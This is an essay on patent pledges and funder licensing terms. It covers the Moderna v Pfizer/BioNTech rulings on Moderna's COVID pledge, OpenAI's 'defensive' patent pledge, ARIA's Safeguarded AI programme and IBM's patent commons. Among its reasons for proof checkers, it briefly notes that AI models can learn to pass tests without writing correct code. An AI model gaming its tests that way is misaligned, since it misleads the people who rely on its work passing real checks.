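On 8 October 2020 Moderna acknowledged in a public statement that other companies were developing vaccines that might use its patented technology. It said that "while the pandemic continues" it would not enforce its COVID-19 patents against anyone making vaccines to fight the pandemic. It also offered to license the patents for use after the pandemic. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech soon learned of the statement. They had decided in January to develop a vaccine together, and in July had agreed to supply the UK with 30 million doses if regulators approved it.

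On 7 March 2022 Moderna issued what it called an update, saying it would never enforce the patents against vaccines made solely for 92 low- and middle-income countries. In other countries, it now expected companies to respect its intellectual property, and it offered licences on commercial terms. Later that year it sued Pfizer and BioNTech in several countries. It asked for damages on sales made after the update but did not try to take their vaccine, Comirnaty, off the market.

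In England, Mr Justice Meade found one patent invalid and the other valid and infringed. Mr Justice Richards heard the dispute over the pledge. Pfizer and BioNTech argued that it protected them until 5 May 2023, when the World Health Organization ended the global emergency. Moderna argued that it stopped applying in the UK by July 2021, when the country had more vaccine than it needed, and that the update had revoked it in any case. The difference could be worth a lot of money, since Comirnaty had reportedly earned more than $75 billion worldwide since the start of 2021, according to Wolters Kluwer's *This may hurt a bit…* (2024).

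### Permission that Moderna could withdraw

Under the UK Patents Act, using a patented invention is infringement only if the patent's owner has not consented. In the High Court's *Pfizer Inc & Anor v Modernatx Inc* (2024), Richards held that Moderna's pledge amounted to consent. He reasoned that a patent gives its owner only a right to stop other people from using the invention, so promising not to enforce it in effect tells people that they may use it. The promise did not have to form part of a contract or mention the UK.

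Moderna objected that Pfizer and BioNTech had started work before the pledge and had always said they were using their own technology, so its patents had never been an obstacle to them. Richards replied that the wording covered everyone "making vaccines intended to combat the pandemic", including companies that had already started. Companies often cannot be sure whether they infringe a patent, so they can benefit from a pledge even if they believe they do not need it. By the same reasoning, a developer of a monitor for AI agents could rely on a pledge without admitting that the patent covered its monitor.

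Richards also rejected the July 2021 date. No vaccine had been authorised in Europe or the United States when Moderna made the pledge, and a reader at the time would have understood a pandemic as a worldwide problem that could not end country by country. But Moderna had given readers no way to work out when its promise would end. If he had to choose between the parties' dates, he preferred May 2023.

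He did not have to choose, because people can ordinarily withdraw consent, and he saw no reason to read the Patents Act differently. He found that the March 2022 update had withdrawn Moderna's consent clearly enough. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that same day that Moderna was prepared to begin enforcing its patents in wealthier countries. Moderna did not have to give advance notice, because it had no contract with the two companies. They therefore had permission from 8 October 2020 to 7 March 2022, and Moderna could claim damages for later sales.

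Even this limited protection is not entirely secure. In an earlier case about whether selling a patented product gives others permission to infringe the patent, a Court of Appeal judge had said that "consent must mean contractual consent". Neither side cited the remark to Richards, who found it himself and decided that it did not bind him because the earlier decision had not depended on it. If a higher court disagreed with him, a public promise that was not a contract might give users no defence under the Act.

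### Why the promise was not binding

To keep their protection until May 2023, Pfizer and BioNTech had to show that Moderna could not take its permission back. They relied on two doctrines of US law.

They first argued that the pledge had created a unilateral contract, in which one side promises something in return for an act, such as a reward for returning a lost watch. Massachusetts law, which governs where Moderna has its headquarters, requires an offer, an acceptance and consideration, meaning something given in return. Richards found that all three were missing.

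Richards found no offer because of the last paragraph of Moderna's statement. Listed US companies routinely attach a warning about "forward-looking statements" to their announcements, because a 1995 law then protects them from shareholders who sue when a prediction turns out wrong. Moderna's warning expressly covered its position on enforcing patents, and said such statements were "neither promises nor guarantees" and reflected only its current expectations. Richards accepted that this was largely boilerplate, but held that a vaccine maker would still have understood from it that Moderna might change its mind. Pfizer and BioNTech objected that this made the pledge pointless, since nobody could safely invest relying on it. He replied that manufacturers could still tell from the pledge that Moderna would probably agree to a binding contract if asked.

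On acceptance, Richards relied on a leading American textbook's example of the lost watch. Someone who returns it may be claiming the reward or may simply be honest, so returning it does not by itself settle whether they have accepted the offer. Pfizer and BioNTech were already making vaccines and had signed contracts to deliver them. They also conceded that they had not relied on the pledge and had not told Moderna that they were acting under it. For these reasons, he found that they had neither accepted an offer nor given anything in return.

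Pfizer and BioNTech also argued that Moderna had waived its rights under US federal law. A waiver is a deliberate surrender of a known right, and it can take effect even if nobody relied on it. Kathleen O'Malley, a retired Federal Circuit judge, testified for the two companies that a patent owner can waive its rights for a limited period. Donald Chisum, who wrote the leading treatise on US patent law, testified for Moderna that a temporary promise not to sue is not a waiver. No US court had decided whether a patent waiver can be temporary.

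Richards preferred Chisum's view. US courts usually treat a promise not to enforce a patent as a matter of implied licence or estoppel, both of which require the user to show reliance. If a temporary promise counted as a waiver, users could avoid that requirement. He added that Moderna could have retracted a waiver before anyone relied on it, and that a US waiver would not make consent under UK law irrevocable. But he said he might well have been attracted to O'Malley's reading with stronger support for it, so a US court could reasonably decide otherwise.

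### The criticism of the boilerplate ruling

In *Moderna's U.K. Vaccine Patent Pledge Cut Short by Boilerplate*, Contreras (2024), a law professor at the University of Utah, welcomes the finding that the pledge had legal effect but objects to the weight the judge gave the warning. He argues that the warning exists to deal with shareholders and "almost certainly played no role" in Moderna's original idea of the pledge. He thinks the pledge should have lasted until the World Health Organization declared the emergency over, 14 months later than the court allowed. He also fears that letting companies retract pledges at will would undermine industries that depend on pledges, from telecommunications to agriculture.

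He is probably right that few vaccine makers would look for the terms of a patent promise in a notice written for investors. But Pfizer and BioNTech would probably have lost even without the boilerplate. Even if Moderna had made an offer, they had not accepted it, and the ruling on waiver depended on the promise being temporary. The boilerplate would do more to weaken the case of a company that had built a factory because of the pledge, since Moderna had warned readers against "undue reliance" on it.

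Contreras also argues that Pfizer could easily show reliance, because it would have priced its vaccine differently if it had expected to pay Moderna a royalty. Richards did not rule on that argument. Pfizer and BioNTech had dropped their claims of estoppel and implied licence before the trial and conceded that they had not relied on the pledge.

### Appeals and other countries

The ruling on the pledge appears not to have been appealed. After the two judgments, Pfizer and BioNTech told the trade publication JUVE Patent that they would seek to appeal over the patent Meade had upheld (Klos, 2024). Meade gave them permission that September and put the question of damages on hold (Claims Journal, 2024). The heading of the Court of Appeal's *ModernaTX -v- Pfizer and others* (2025) lists only Meade's judgment as under appeal. The court dismissed that appeal on 1 August 2025, holding that the patent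 was new and that Comirnaty infringed it. Later that month, Klos (2025) described the British trial over the pledge as concluded.

In Germany, the Düsseldorf Regional Court reached the same result on the pledge. Pfizer and BioNTech did not dispute that they had used the patented invention, but claimed that Moderna's press release entitled them to do so until 5 May 2023. On 5 March 2025 the court ordered them to pay damages. The judges held that Moderna had revoked its permission with the second press release, on 7 March 2022 (Klos, 2025, *Moderna and Freshfields triumph in Düsseldorf against BioNTech and Pfizer*). An appeal was still pending in August 2025. *Patent pledges in global crises* (vom Feld and Kücking, 2025), an analysis of the decision by two lawyers, concludes that it is risky to rely solely on informal public declarations.

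In the Netherlands, a court in The Hague found the patent invalid in 2023, so the pledge would matter there only if Moderna won its appeal. The American case could matter most for AI, because many companies making AI pledges are American, but it has been on hold since April 2024 while the parties contest the validity of two of Moderna's patents. Big Molecule Watch's *Vaccine Patent Litigation*, a tracker of US cases with entries up to June 2026, lists no ruling on the pledge. A US judge could still disagree with Richards about waiver or accept that Pfizer relied on the pledge when it set its prices.

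Moderna has since made such an argument itself. CureVac, another vaccine developer, sued it in April 2026 over ten mRNA patents, and Moderna cited a broken promise not to assert patents in its response, according to ip fray's *Moderna calls itself the "true innovator" in response to CureVac* (2026).

### What someone relying on a pledge must show

The table sets out the legal routes by which a pledge may bind its maker.

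| Route | What the user must show | Whether the owner can withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Consent under UK law | A public statement that covers what the user does | Yes, by a clear statement |
| Contract | An offer, acceptance, and something given in return | Not during the agreed term |
| Waiver under US law | That the owner knowingly and permanently gave up the right | Only until someone relies on it |
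| Implied licence or estoppel | That the owner's words or actions led the user to expect no lawsuit, and that the user relied on this | Generally not to the harm of a user who has relied on them |
| Market reliance, a proposed theory | A public pledge of a kind on which an industry would rely | Not unless the owner can show that the user did not rely on it |

Suppose a large company patents a way of stopping an AI agent when its behaviour looks dangerous, and pledges not to enforce the patent. A start-up chooses that method over an alternative because of the pledge and spends two years building a product around it. The company then withdraws the pledge and sues. The start-up has a good argument for estoppel if it can produce the notes in which it compared the two methods. A firm that was already selling the same product before the pledge would be in much the same position as Pfizer.

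Most users of free safety tools would find it hard to prove that they relied on a patent pledge. A programmer who adds an open-source monitor to a project is unlikely to record that a pledge influenced the choice. Contreras proposed the market-reliance theory in 2015 to address this. It starts from promissory estoppel, the rule that a court may enforce a promise if someone reasonably relied on it to their detriment, and adds a presumption from US securities law. When a company misleads the public, courts can presume that investors relied on the false statement, because it affected the share price they all paid. Contreras argues that a public pledge similarly affects what a whole industry builds, so a court should presume that each user relied on it unless the patent owner proves otherwise.

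The theory would help the programmer, but it might not have saved Pfizer and BioNTech in England, where their own concession would have rebutted the presumption. It is also a scholar's proposal, not settled law, so users should still collect evidence. One easy way is to write to the patent owner to say that they are using the invention because of the pledge. This creates a record of reliance and makes it easier to argue that they accepted an offer. Pinsent Masons' *Patent judgments highlight ramifications of Covid vaccine pledges* quotes an expert who advises businesses to keep reassessing whether they need a licence.

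### OpenAI's one-sentence pledge

OpenAI published its pledge in October 2024, on a web page that now carries the date 4 February 2025. In a single sentence, OpenAI pledges that it will use its patents only "defensively". The pledge does not protect anyone who brings or threatens a claim or other proceeding against OpenAI, anyone who helps another party to do so, or anyone whose activities "harm us or our users".

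The patent law professor Dennis Crouch points out that OpenAI does not define "defensively". The word could mean only that OpenAI will countersue companies that sue it over patents. A reader of Crouch's post noted that it could also cover using patents to resist another company's demand for licence fees.

OpenAI's condition about claims also covers claims that don't involve patents, whereas a party forfeits the Protocol Labs pledge only by making a patent claim. A novelist who sued OpenAI for training a model on copyrighted books could lose the protection of OpenAI's pledge, and so might an expert who testified for the novelist.

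The exception for harm is the widest. *OpenAI's patent licensing "promise" is not what it seems* (2024), a commentary by the US law firm MBHB, argues that OpenAI could reasonably invoke it against any competitor, or against a critic, whether or not the criticism was fair. OpenAI could even sue the maker of an unreliable chatbot for harming customers they share. Safety researchers have a similar problem, because a team that publishes a way around a model's safeguards may help attackers for a few weeks, even if the publication leads OpenAI to fix the weakness.

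A court might well read "harm" more narrowly. On the same page OpenAI commits to "broad access" and says it supports other people's use and development of AI, which would make little sense if ordinary competition ended the protection. But a researcher could be sure of this only after a lawsuit.

MBHB also calls the pledge "an aspiration, not an obligation", and says it would give nobody a defence in court, OpenAI can withdraw it at any time, and it is unlikely to bind anyone who buys the patents. The Moderna ruling supports the point about withdrawal but contradicts the claim about a defence, at least for UK patents, since a statement on a website protected Pfizer and BioNTech for 17 months. MBHB was probably thinking of US law, where the question is still open.

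Crouch contrasts the pledge, which he thinks costs OpenAI little, with IBM's in 2005, which covered 500 listed patents and was irrevocable.

Under Richards's approach, people relying on OpenAI's pledge would have one advantage over Pfizer. It looks more as if OpenAI meant to make an offer, because it uses the words "pledge" and "commit" and did not attach a warning about forward-looking statements. Acceptance would still be a problem, because OpenAI asks users only not to attack or harm it, and most developers would have refrained anyway, just as Pfizer would have made vaccines anyway. An argument based on US waiver would also be hard to make, because OpenAI has kept the right to use its patents defensively and so has not given them up. In England, a judge following Richards would probably find that developers have OpenAI's consent, and that OpenAI can revoke it.

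The exceptions also make reliance harder to prove. A vaccine maker could tell from its own activity that Moderna's pledge covered it, but a developer cannot tell from its own work whether OpenAI regards that work as harmful. A court may therefore doubt that it was reasonable to invest based on the promise. The key sentence is still the one that MBHB quoted in October 2024, but OpenAI could change its web page without notice, so a developer who depends on the promise should keep a dated copy of the page.

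### The case for a loose promise

A patent holder can't foresee everyone who might misuse its inventions. Suppose a criminal group copies OpenAI's agent software and uses the copy to defraud OpenAI's customers. The group has never sued anyone, so under the Protocol Labs wording OpenAI could not use its software patents against it. The exception for harm would let OpenAI do so.

A loose promise is also easier to obtain. A company's lawyers may approve a short statement of policy when they would refuse to bind the company for twenty years. As Richards noted, such a statement can still be useful because it shows users that the owner would probably grant a licence. Even in court, Moderna has partly honoured its pledge by not asking for damages on sales before March 2022. But it reserved the right to argue that damages for later sales should take account of the head start its competitors had gained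 by then.

Patents do little to stop criminals, though. Fraudsters who hide their identity will ignore an infringement suit, which can take years, and fraud is already illegal. The exception is more likely to deter people who respond to legal threats, such as rival companies and academic researchers. A company could keep most of the flexibility by limiting the exception to conduct that a court has found to be criminal. Alternatively, it could reserve the right to exclude a named party after publishing its reasons and giving notice.

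### Drafting a pledge that lasts

Moderna could have avoided the argument over duration by tying the end of its pledge to the World Health Organization's declaration. A pledge is simplest if it lasts until the patents expire. If the owner wants a shorter period, it should choose a calendar date or an event that an outside body will announce. A promise to share safety patents "while advanced AI remains dangerous" would invite the same argument because it specifies neither.

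The pledge should state explicitly that it is irrevocable, that the owner intends it to be legally binding, and that others may rely on it. The owner should not publish it in a press release that carries a warning about forward-looking statements. The word "irrevocable" might not be enough if an English court treats the promise as mere consent. A deed is stronger under English law because it is a formal document that can bind its maker even though the beneficiaries give nothing in return. A funder can also put the promise in its grant contract, which gives at least the funder a right to enforce it. An owner that insists on being able to withdraw can promise a year's notice and continued protection for everyone who has already adopted the invention.

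To bind its successors, the owner can adopt an inventor agreement like the one Protocol Labs uses, or promise to make every buyer and exclusive licensee accept the same terms.

The owner should define the **beneficiaries** by what they do. A pledge on a monitoring patent could cover anyone, in any country, who builds, tests, runs or sells software for monitoring AI systems, including those who started before the pledge. Moderna argued that its own statement did not cover companies already at work and was not consent under UK law because it never mentioned the UK. The statement also did not name a governing law, so the High Court had to decide which country's law applied before it could consider whether there was a contract.

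## Open terms in a public programme: ARIA's Safeguarded AI

A funder can settle many of these drafting points before research begins by making open terms a condition of the grant. ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, did this for one part of its Safeguarded AI programme and planned to keep another part secret. It has since cancelled the secret part, and its reasons for opening the rest have changed.

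ARIA has put £59 million into the programme, which began in mid-2024 and should finish at the end of 2027. The original aim was to get useful work out of powerful AI systems without having to trust them. Experts would write a mathematical description of something such as a power grid, called a "world model", and a safety specification, such as a limit on the probability of a blackout. An AI system would propose a way of running the grid together with a proof that it met the specification, and a "gatekeeper" would check the proof before the proposal was used on the real grid. ARIA split the work into shared tooling for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning to train the AI systems, and applications in fields such as energy and healthcare.

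### The rule for the shared tools

The terms for the tooling first appeared in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals from April of that year:

- Anything that is not software carries a CC BY licence.
- Software carries both the MIT licence and Apache 2.0.
- Any patent comes with a non-aggression pledge.

ARIA linked to the Protocol Labs pledge as an example, so teams seem free to word their own. It offered up to £3.5 million in the first year for 10 to 16 mathematical projects on these terms. *Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA's February call, uses the same terms and offered £14.2 million to turn the mathematics into software.

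The rule has no written exceptions, but it covers only intellectual property that the funded projects create. For example, a company that joined the programme with a patent it obtained in 2022 on a faster way to check proofs would not have to pledge that patent. If the company contributed code that uses the method, the patent grant in Apache 2.0 would protect people who run the code, but not a foreign regulator that writes its own checker from the published mathematics.

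The published terms also do not bind someone who later buys a pledged patent. ARIA wrote in 2024 that it wanted the work to be "free from patent encumbrances". Barring patents on the tooling and requiring prompt publication would have brought it closer to that goal.

### A platform that rivals could trust

In 2024 ARIA justified openness mainly by how useful the tools could become. It hoped a community would form around them and apply them outside AI safety, in climate modelling, engineering, insurance and economics. It compared them with the relational model of databases, which Edgar Codd published in 1970 and which led to SQL, the language most databases still use.

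In its February 2025 call, ARIA added a reason for openness specific to AI safety. It described the tooling as the eventual platform for a "global assurance mechanism" that many parties could use to verify claims about AI systems' compliance with internationally agreed norms. It called the open approach critical to "justified trust" among those parties.

An American company might offer a French regulator a proof that its AI system will keep the risk of a blackout below an agreed limit. A small program can check the proof mechanically, so the regulator does not need to trust the company or know how the system found the proof, but it does need to trust the checker. If the checker were a closed British product, the regulator would have to take the vendor's word that it worked and contained no back door. With an open checker, the regulator can read the code, compile its own copy, and write a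 second checker from the published definitions to see whether the two agree.

This is a stronger argument for free licences than the general one about inspection, because governments that distrust one another are unlikely to accept a checker that one of them could withdraw. Each would want to run, change and replace it without permission. The patent pledge would cover replacements that the code licences do not.

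### The secret half

ARIA planned very different terms for the AI systems that would find proofs, which must be far more capable than those that check them. It intended to give a single UK organisation £18 million to develop these systems. ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest*, a notice to possible founders, describes research in a secure environment, with measures to stop leaks of model weights and most concrete algorithmic ideas. The organisation could file patents without a pledge, but ARIA thought trade secrets would suit most of the organisation's inventions better. Much of the research would not be public by default, but ARIA would encourage the organisation to share information with counterparts abroad, particularly where their systems had to work together safely.

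ARIA's reason was concern about misuse. An AI system that can find a plan guaranteed to keep a power grid stable could presumably also find one to bring the grid down, if someone reversed the goal. Trade secrecy suits that concern better than a patent, which would publish the method.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the April call for teams to plan the organisation, barred for-profit companies and universities from hosting it directly, because ARIA did not expect either to meet its standards for governance and security. A company could still set up a UK non-profit affiliate, provided the affiliate had its own board and legal structure.

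By then ARIA had stopped recommending trade secrets and set no requirement on intellectual property. It asked applicants to propose their own policy, with its standard terms as the default, and to answer questions about it:

- How would they choose between a patent and a trade secret for each invention?
- When would they release an invention openly in the public interest?
- What licences, if any, would they offer?
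- How would they prevent the intellectual property from leaving the organisation and its mission, whether through a restructuring, a spin-off or an exclusive licence to somebody else?

The last question concerns transfers, which are also a weakness of patent pledges. A non-profit could train a valuable model and license it exclusively to a spin-off company, so that its board kept the mission statement but had nothing left to govern. The legal form helps only a little. ARIA suggested the community interest company, which UK law prevents from transferring its assets for less than they are worth, but such a company can still sell them at full price. A stronger answer would have given an outside body, such as ARIA, a veto over any transfer.

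*Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA's June call for the £18 million, repeated the questions. Applicants could write up to 40 pages on organisation and 10 on the technical plan. ARIA never asked the tooling teams what would happen if they sold their patents, although outsiders were supposed to rely on the teams' pledges for decades.

### ARIA changes course

Applications for the £18 million closed on 1 October 2025, and within two months ARIA had cancelled the award. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he now expected many of the capabilities the organisation was meant to develop to arrive soon anyway. He also thought ARIA would more likely than not have selected none of the applicants.

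ARIA later added to its *Safeguarded AI* web page that fast progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk, dual-use AI might not become openly available. If people can get such systems elsewhere, a secret British laboratory does much less to protect the public.

The programme has a new director, Nora Ammann, and a new thesis, dated May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that the £18 million has gone to the shared tooling, to make it more ambitious and finish it sooner. She also thinks timely international consensus on the gatekeeper approach has become less likely. The programme will instead try to make society more resilient, starting with computer security.

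The rule for the tooling remains, but its wording is looser. Ammann says that the work is open-source or permissively licensed "by default", whereas the earlier calls said what teams "shall" do. She does not repeat the three terms. ARIA has said that existing tooling contracts do not change, so teams it had already funded should still have to make a patent pledge.

### What remains of the original reason

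The February 2025 argument depended on governments agreeing on norms for AI and then needing neutral ground on which to check compliance. Without those norms, governments have no compliance to check on the platform.

A smaller version of the argument still holds. Ammann observes that a proof's usefulness depends on who is willing to act on it, such as a regulator accepting a company's safety case or a team building on another team's verified component. Both cases require a checker that each side trusts, but not a treaty. However, a British regulator and a British company share a legal system and can rely on contracts, auditors and certified products. An open checker is convenient for them, whereas rival governments might have accepted no other kind.

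The open licences also mean that if governments reached an agreement in 2030, the tools would still be available to all of them on the same terms, provided someone had kept the tools working. ARIA had planned for the machine-learning organisation to take over maintenance of the tooling's code in August or September 2027, but it cancelled the organisation. Ammann lists how to care for an open-source commons among the questions she has yet to answer.

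The current case for openness is mostly about adoption. Ammann expects other people to build the most important applications after the programme ends, and open tools make that easier. Dalrymple also wants the leading AI companies to use the toolkit when training their models. A model can learn to pass a set of tests without writing correct code, but a proof has to cover every possible input, so feedback from a proof checker is harder to cheat.

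This last reason is in tension with Bostrom's defence of openness about safety, which was strongest for techniques that do not spill over into general capability. ARIA wants the spillover. Dalrymple calls it a win for both sides, because models that are better at proofs will make the tools more useful. Skill at proofs is probably one of the safer abilities to spread, since it helps people check what AI systems produce, but it is not harmless. ARIA itself says it hopes to use the same capabilities that are now making cyberattacks cheaper for verified defences.

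### Closed products with public proofs

A closed product may sometimes be adopted more widely than an open one. Ammann accepts this for applications, where commercial sale may attract investment and bring verified software into real use. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for security software with machine-checked proofs, takes this approach. Teams own the systems they build and any tools they make along the way, but they must publish all their specifications and proofs so that outsiders can inspect the claims and the evidence for them. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page now lists eight funded projects, with targets that include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices.

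Under these terms, a team could sell a closed firewall and publish the proof that it blocks unauthorised traffic. A customer could check that the proof was valid but might not be able to tell whether it described the firewall they bought. Ammann raises this problem, noting that a person who did not produce a proof needs good reason to think it concerns the system in question. A proof about a program also has to refer to the program, so a team that publishes a complete proof may reveal most of its code. Cryptographic methods might let a company show that a proof exists without disclosing the details, but Ammann says these methods need further work.

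If a team takes no steps towards selling or deploying its system within 12 months of the project's end, ARIA may reassign the commercial rights or require an open or permissive release. This departs from ARIA (2024), which presented the agency's decision not to own funded inventions or have automatic rights to step in as a way to remove a barrier for industry. The new clause is a sensible compromise for software that might otherwise sit unused, though a team could probably satisfy it with modest steps.

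ARIA's usual terms also include a fee to the UK when an overseas company commercialises an invention that ARIA paid for. An American company that downloads the open tooling under the MIT licence owes no such fee. That could become a political problem, since ARIA already faces criticism for benefiting foreign firms. *Dominic Cummings' "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms* quotes the chair of the House of Commons science committee, who finds it unclear how funding American technology companies meets ARIA's legal duty to benefit the UK. ARIA replied that over 80% of its funding goes to UK-based teams and that its contracts bring benefits back to the UK. To defend the open tooling, it would have to argue that Britain gains from safer AI everywhere.

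### What other funders ask

The Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute, funds alignment research. According to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the project had £27 million by February 2026 and made its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries. ARIA is one of its backers, but the project has no equivalent of ARIA's rule.

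The standard agreement for grants from DSIT, the government department behind the institute, leaves all rights in the results with the grant holder. The government receives a permanent, royalty-free, worldwide licence "for the purpose of supporting other projects". The agreement's definition of use includes publishing the work, sublicensing it and selling products based on it. Officials could therefore pass a monitoring method to another team they support. It is less clear whether they could release it to everyone, because that might go beyond supporting other projects. A start-up with no connection to the government would have to ask the grant holder for permission to use it.

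The agreement defines confidential information to include any information that the parties develop in the course of the funded work, which, read literally, covers the findings themselves. The department is unlikely to intend to stop researchers from publishing, since the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* tells applicants to explain how they will share their results. A cautious university lawyer might still want written permission before researchers publish.

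According to the same guidance, the Alignment Project accepts applications from companies, typically offers grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and promises venture capital for commercial solutions. This helps to explain why its terms differ from ARIA's. Investors usually want a company to own something that its rivals cannot copy, so a rule like ARIA's would put some applicants off. ARIA also needed its tooling teams to build one platform that everybody could use, while the Alignment Project wants many separate ideas. The terms matter more for software and patents than for academic theory, where the two approaches may have similar results because academics mostly publish anyway.

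| Programme | Who owns the results | What teams must release | Patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI, tooling | The team | Everything, under CC BY or under MIT and Apache 2.0 | Pledge required |
| Safeguarded AI, machine learning (cancelled) | The non-profit host | Whatever the host proposed and ARIA accepted | No pledge required |
| Safeguarded AI, computer security | The team | Specifications and proofs | No pledge required |
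| Alignment Project, DSIT grants | The grant holder | No open-licence rule | Government gets a licence |

EPSRC, the main UK public funder of engineering research, has terms closer to the Alignment Project's. Its *Protecting your intellectual property* makes no claim to inventions and sets no prescriptive rules for managing them, so a university may patent a safety method and license it to a single company. ARIA has used its open approach again in its *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026), which offers money for open-source AI agents and reusable components. fundsforNGOs, a website that summarises grants, reports that all funded outputs must carry permissive licences.

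### Exceptions and who decides them

Model weights are the most common exception to open release, because a leak is irreversible. ARIA wanted its machine-learning organisation to have security strong enough to prevent leaks. The organisation would also have needed a formal process for reviewing each release, whether of weights, a publication, a commercial licence or access through an online service. ARIA required a diverse board whose sole mission was to ensure that these decisions served humanity. Social scientists elsewhere in the programme would have tested the process for weaknesses. ARIA cancelled the organisation before any of this was in operation, so it is unknown how the board would have handled a hard case.

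A rule like the one for ARIA's tooling would make a team release its held-out test questions with everything else. These questions need an exception, because publishing them spoils the test. The team would do better to publish the testing code, the scoring method and some sample questions, and to release the remaining questions when a new set replaces them. The team that wrote the test is the natural one to decide when to do this, unless it also sells testing and profits from keeping the questions private, in which case an independent body could hold them. Formal specifications mostly avoid the problem, because a developer that has read the specification still has to satisfy it in every case.

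Methods that could be misused are harder to define in advance. In ARIA's security programme, a "red team" of hired attackers watches each system being built, tries to break it, and reports every successful attack in enough detail for others to reproduce it. Such a report could help criminals until the developers had fixed the flaw. The duty to publish covers only specifications and proofs, so ARIA and the teams can keep the attacks private. Even a specification helps an attacker a little, since it shows which threats the proof leaves out. ARIA accepts that risk because nobody could judge the guarantee without the specification.

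These terms let different parties make exceptions. A grant holder in the Alignment Project mostly decides for itself, subject to the government's licence. For a year, a team in the security programme decides what to do with its software, after which ARIA may step in. For the tooling, ARIA decided everything in advance, which suits a proof checker but leaves no procedure for surprises. If a tooling team found a proof method that also exposed flaws in widely used encryption software, its contract would require it to publish, and it would have no named person to ask for an exception.

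A funder could fix this with a short clause that names a decision-maker who does not profit from secrecy, requires a written reason, and sets a date on which the exception lapses unless renewed. Without that date, a temporary exception could easily become permanent, because the team would have moved on to other work and outsiders might not know there was anything to ask for.

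## Does opening patents spread a technology? Evidence from software, green technology and safety devices

ARIA hopes that open terms will bring its tools more users. Researchers have looked for that effect after two patent pledges, both started by IBM, and got different results. After IBM opened 500 software patents in 2005, start-ups launched more open-source products in the markets those patents covered. After IBM and other large companies began opening environmental patents in 2008, the inventions spread no faster than before.

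### IBM's promise to open-source developers

In March 2003 the software company SCO Group sued IBM for $1 billion, alleging that IBM had copied code from the Unix operating system into Linux. A report in 2004 suggested that Linux might infringe several hundred patents. IBM countersued, helped set up a legal fund for customers SCO had targeted, and promised in August 2004 not to enforce its patents against the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. In January 2005 it opened 500 patents to anyone working on or using open-source software. Other companies added 29 more to the collection, known as the Patent Commons. An online database listed every patent, and users did not have to sign anything.

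IBM had a commercial reason for this. It sold computers, closed programs and services that worked with Linux, so it gained when other people wrote software for Linux.

Wen, Ceccagnoli and Forman (2016), in *Opening Up Intellectual Property Strategy*, tested whether IBM's patent pledge drew start-ups into open-source software. They divided software into 33 markets, such as databases and fax programs, and counted the pledged patent claims related to each. They used press releases from 2,054 US software start-ups between 1999 and 2009 to record each firm's first open-source product in each market, and found 242 such launches by only 85 firms. Their statistical model compares each market with itself over time and removes changes that affected every market in the same year. If the pledge helped, launches should have risen most in the markets where IBM had pledged the most claims.

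Launches rose most in the markets with the most pledged claims. In the top quarter of markets by pledged claims, the average rose from 1.39 launches a year before 2005 to 1.84 afterwards, while in the bottom quarter it fell from 0.28 to 0.16. In the statistical model, 10% more pledged claims went with 1% to 3% more launches, depending on the version. The simplest version gave 1.6%, which was only weakly significant. These estimates imply that doubling the pledged claims in every market would go with about 7% to 23% more launches. The whole sample had about 22 launches a year, so the increase would be from one or two to five launches a year.

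The link between pledged claims and launches was stronger in markets where new products build heavily on earlier inventions, which Wen and colleagues measured by how often a market's patents cite older patents in the same market. A 10% increase in pledged claims went with about 1% more launches in the markets where this happened least and 4% to 5.5% more where it happened most. A start-up in such a market is likely to infringe somebody's patent whatever it builds, so it has more to gain from a pledge.

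The promise also seemed to matter more where a few companies owned most of the important patents. Some economists had thought scattered ownership was worse for a newcomer, who would have to negotiate with many owners, while others thought a large owner had more to gain from each lawsuit. The results lean towards the second view, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the model also allowed for how much each market built on earlier work.

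### Did the promise cause the launches?

IBM chose which patents to pledge, and it pledged the most in operating systems, file management and databases, where it already owned the most patents. Open-source software might have grown fastest in these markets anyway. Open-source launches in these markets had begun to rise in 2003 and 2004, before the Patent Commons existed. Wen and colleagues attribute this rise to IBM's earlier legal moves in support of Linux, and they found no similar rise in 2002, before SCO sued. They therefore treat the Patent Commons as a marker for everything IBM did to protect open-source developers.

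They also checked launches of closed products, which IBM's promise did not protect. These launches did not rise significantly with the number of pledged claims, whereas open-source launches did. The researchers acknowledge that this check is limited because 45% of the closed-product launches had no product code and so could not be assigned to a market.

Neither check rules out another explanation, which is IBM's own spending on Linux. In 2001 IBM said it would spend $1 billion over three years on making Linux more suitable for businesses. If that money made Linux more attractive from about 2003, start-ups would have launched more open-source products, and no more closed ones, even without a patent pledge. *Patent Commons, Thickets, and Open Source Software Entry by Start-Up Firms* (Wen, Ceccagnoli and Forman, 2013), an earlier draft of the 2016 article, tried to get round such problems by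 using formal oppositions to IBM patents at the European Patent Office as a sign of where those patents were getting in people's way. It reported similar results. The 2016 article still warns that it had no truly independent source of variation in what IBM pledged.

The pledge probably did help, since the timing fits and the effect was largest where patents should be the greatest obstacle. But the study does not separate two possible reasons: start-ups may have used the pledged inventions, or they may have felt safer with IBM's lawyers and patents on their side. A university that pledges one patent on an AI monitor could offer developers the invention but not that protection. The study also counted only product launches, so it does not show how many people used the new products.

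### The Eco-Patent Commons

IBM launched the Eco-Patent Commons in January 2008 with Nokia, Pitney Bowes and Sony. Thirteen companies eventually joined and pledged 248 patents on 94 inventions, such as ways of treating wastewater and removing contaminants from soil. Members paid no fee. They promised irrevocably not to enforce the patents against uses that benefited the environment, unless the user asserted patents against them. Nobody added a patent after 2011, and the organisation closed in 2016, although its members' promises still stand.

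The founders of the Eco-Patent Commons assumed that large companies own useful environmental patents that have little to do with their main business. *Assessing the Effectiveness of the Eco-Patent Commons* (Contreras, Hall and Helmers, 2018) compares such patents to old baby clothes in the attic, which somebody else could use and the owner would lose little by giving away.

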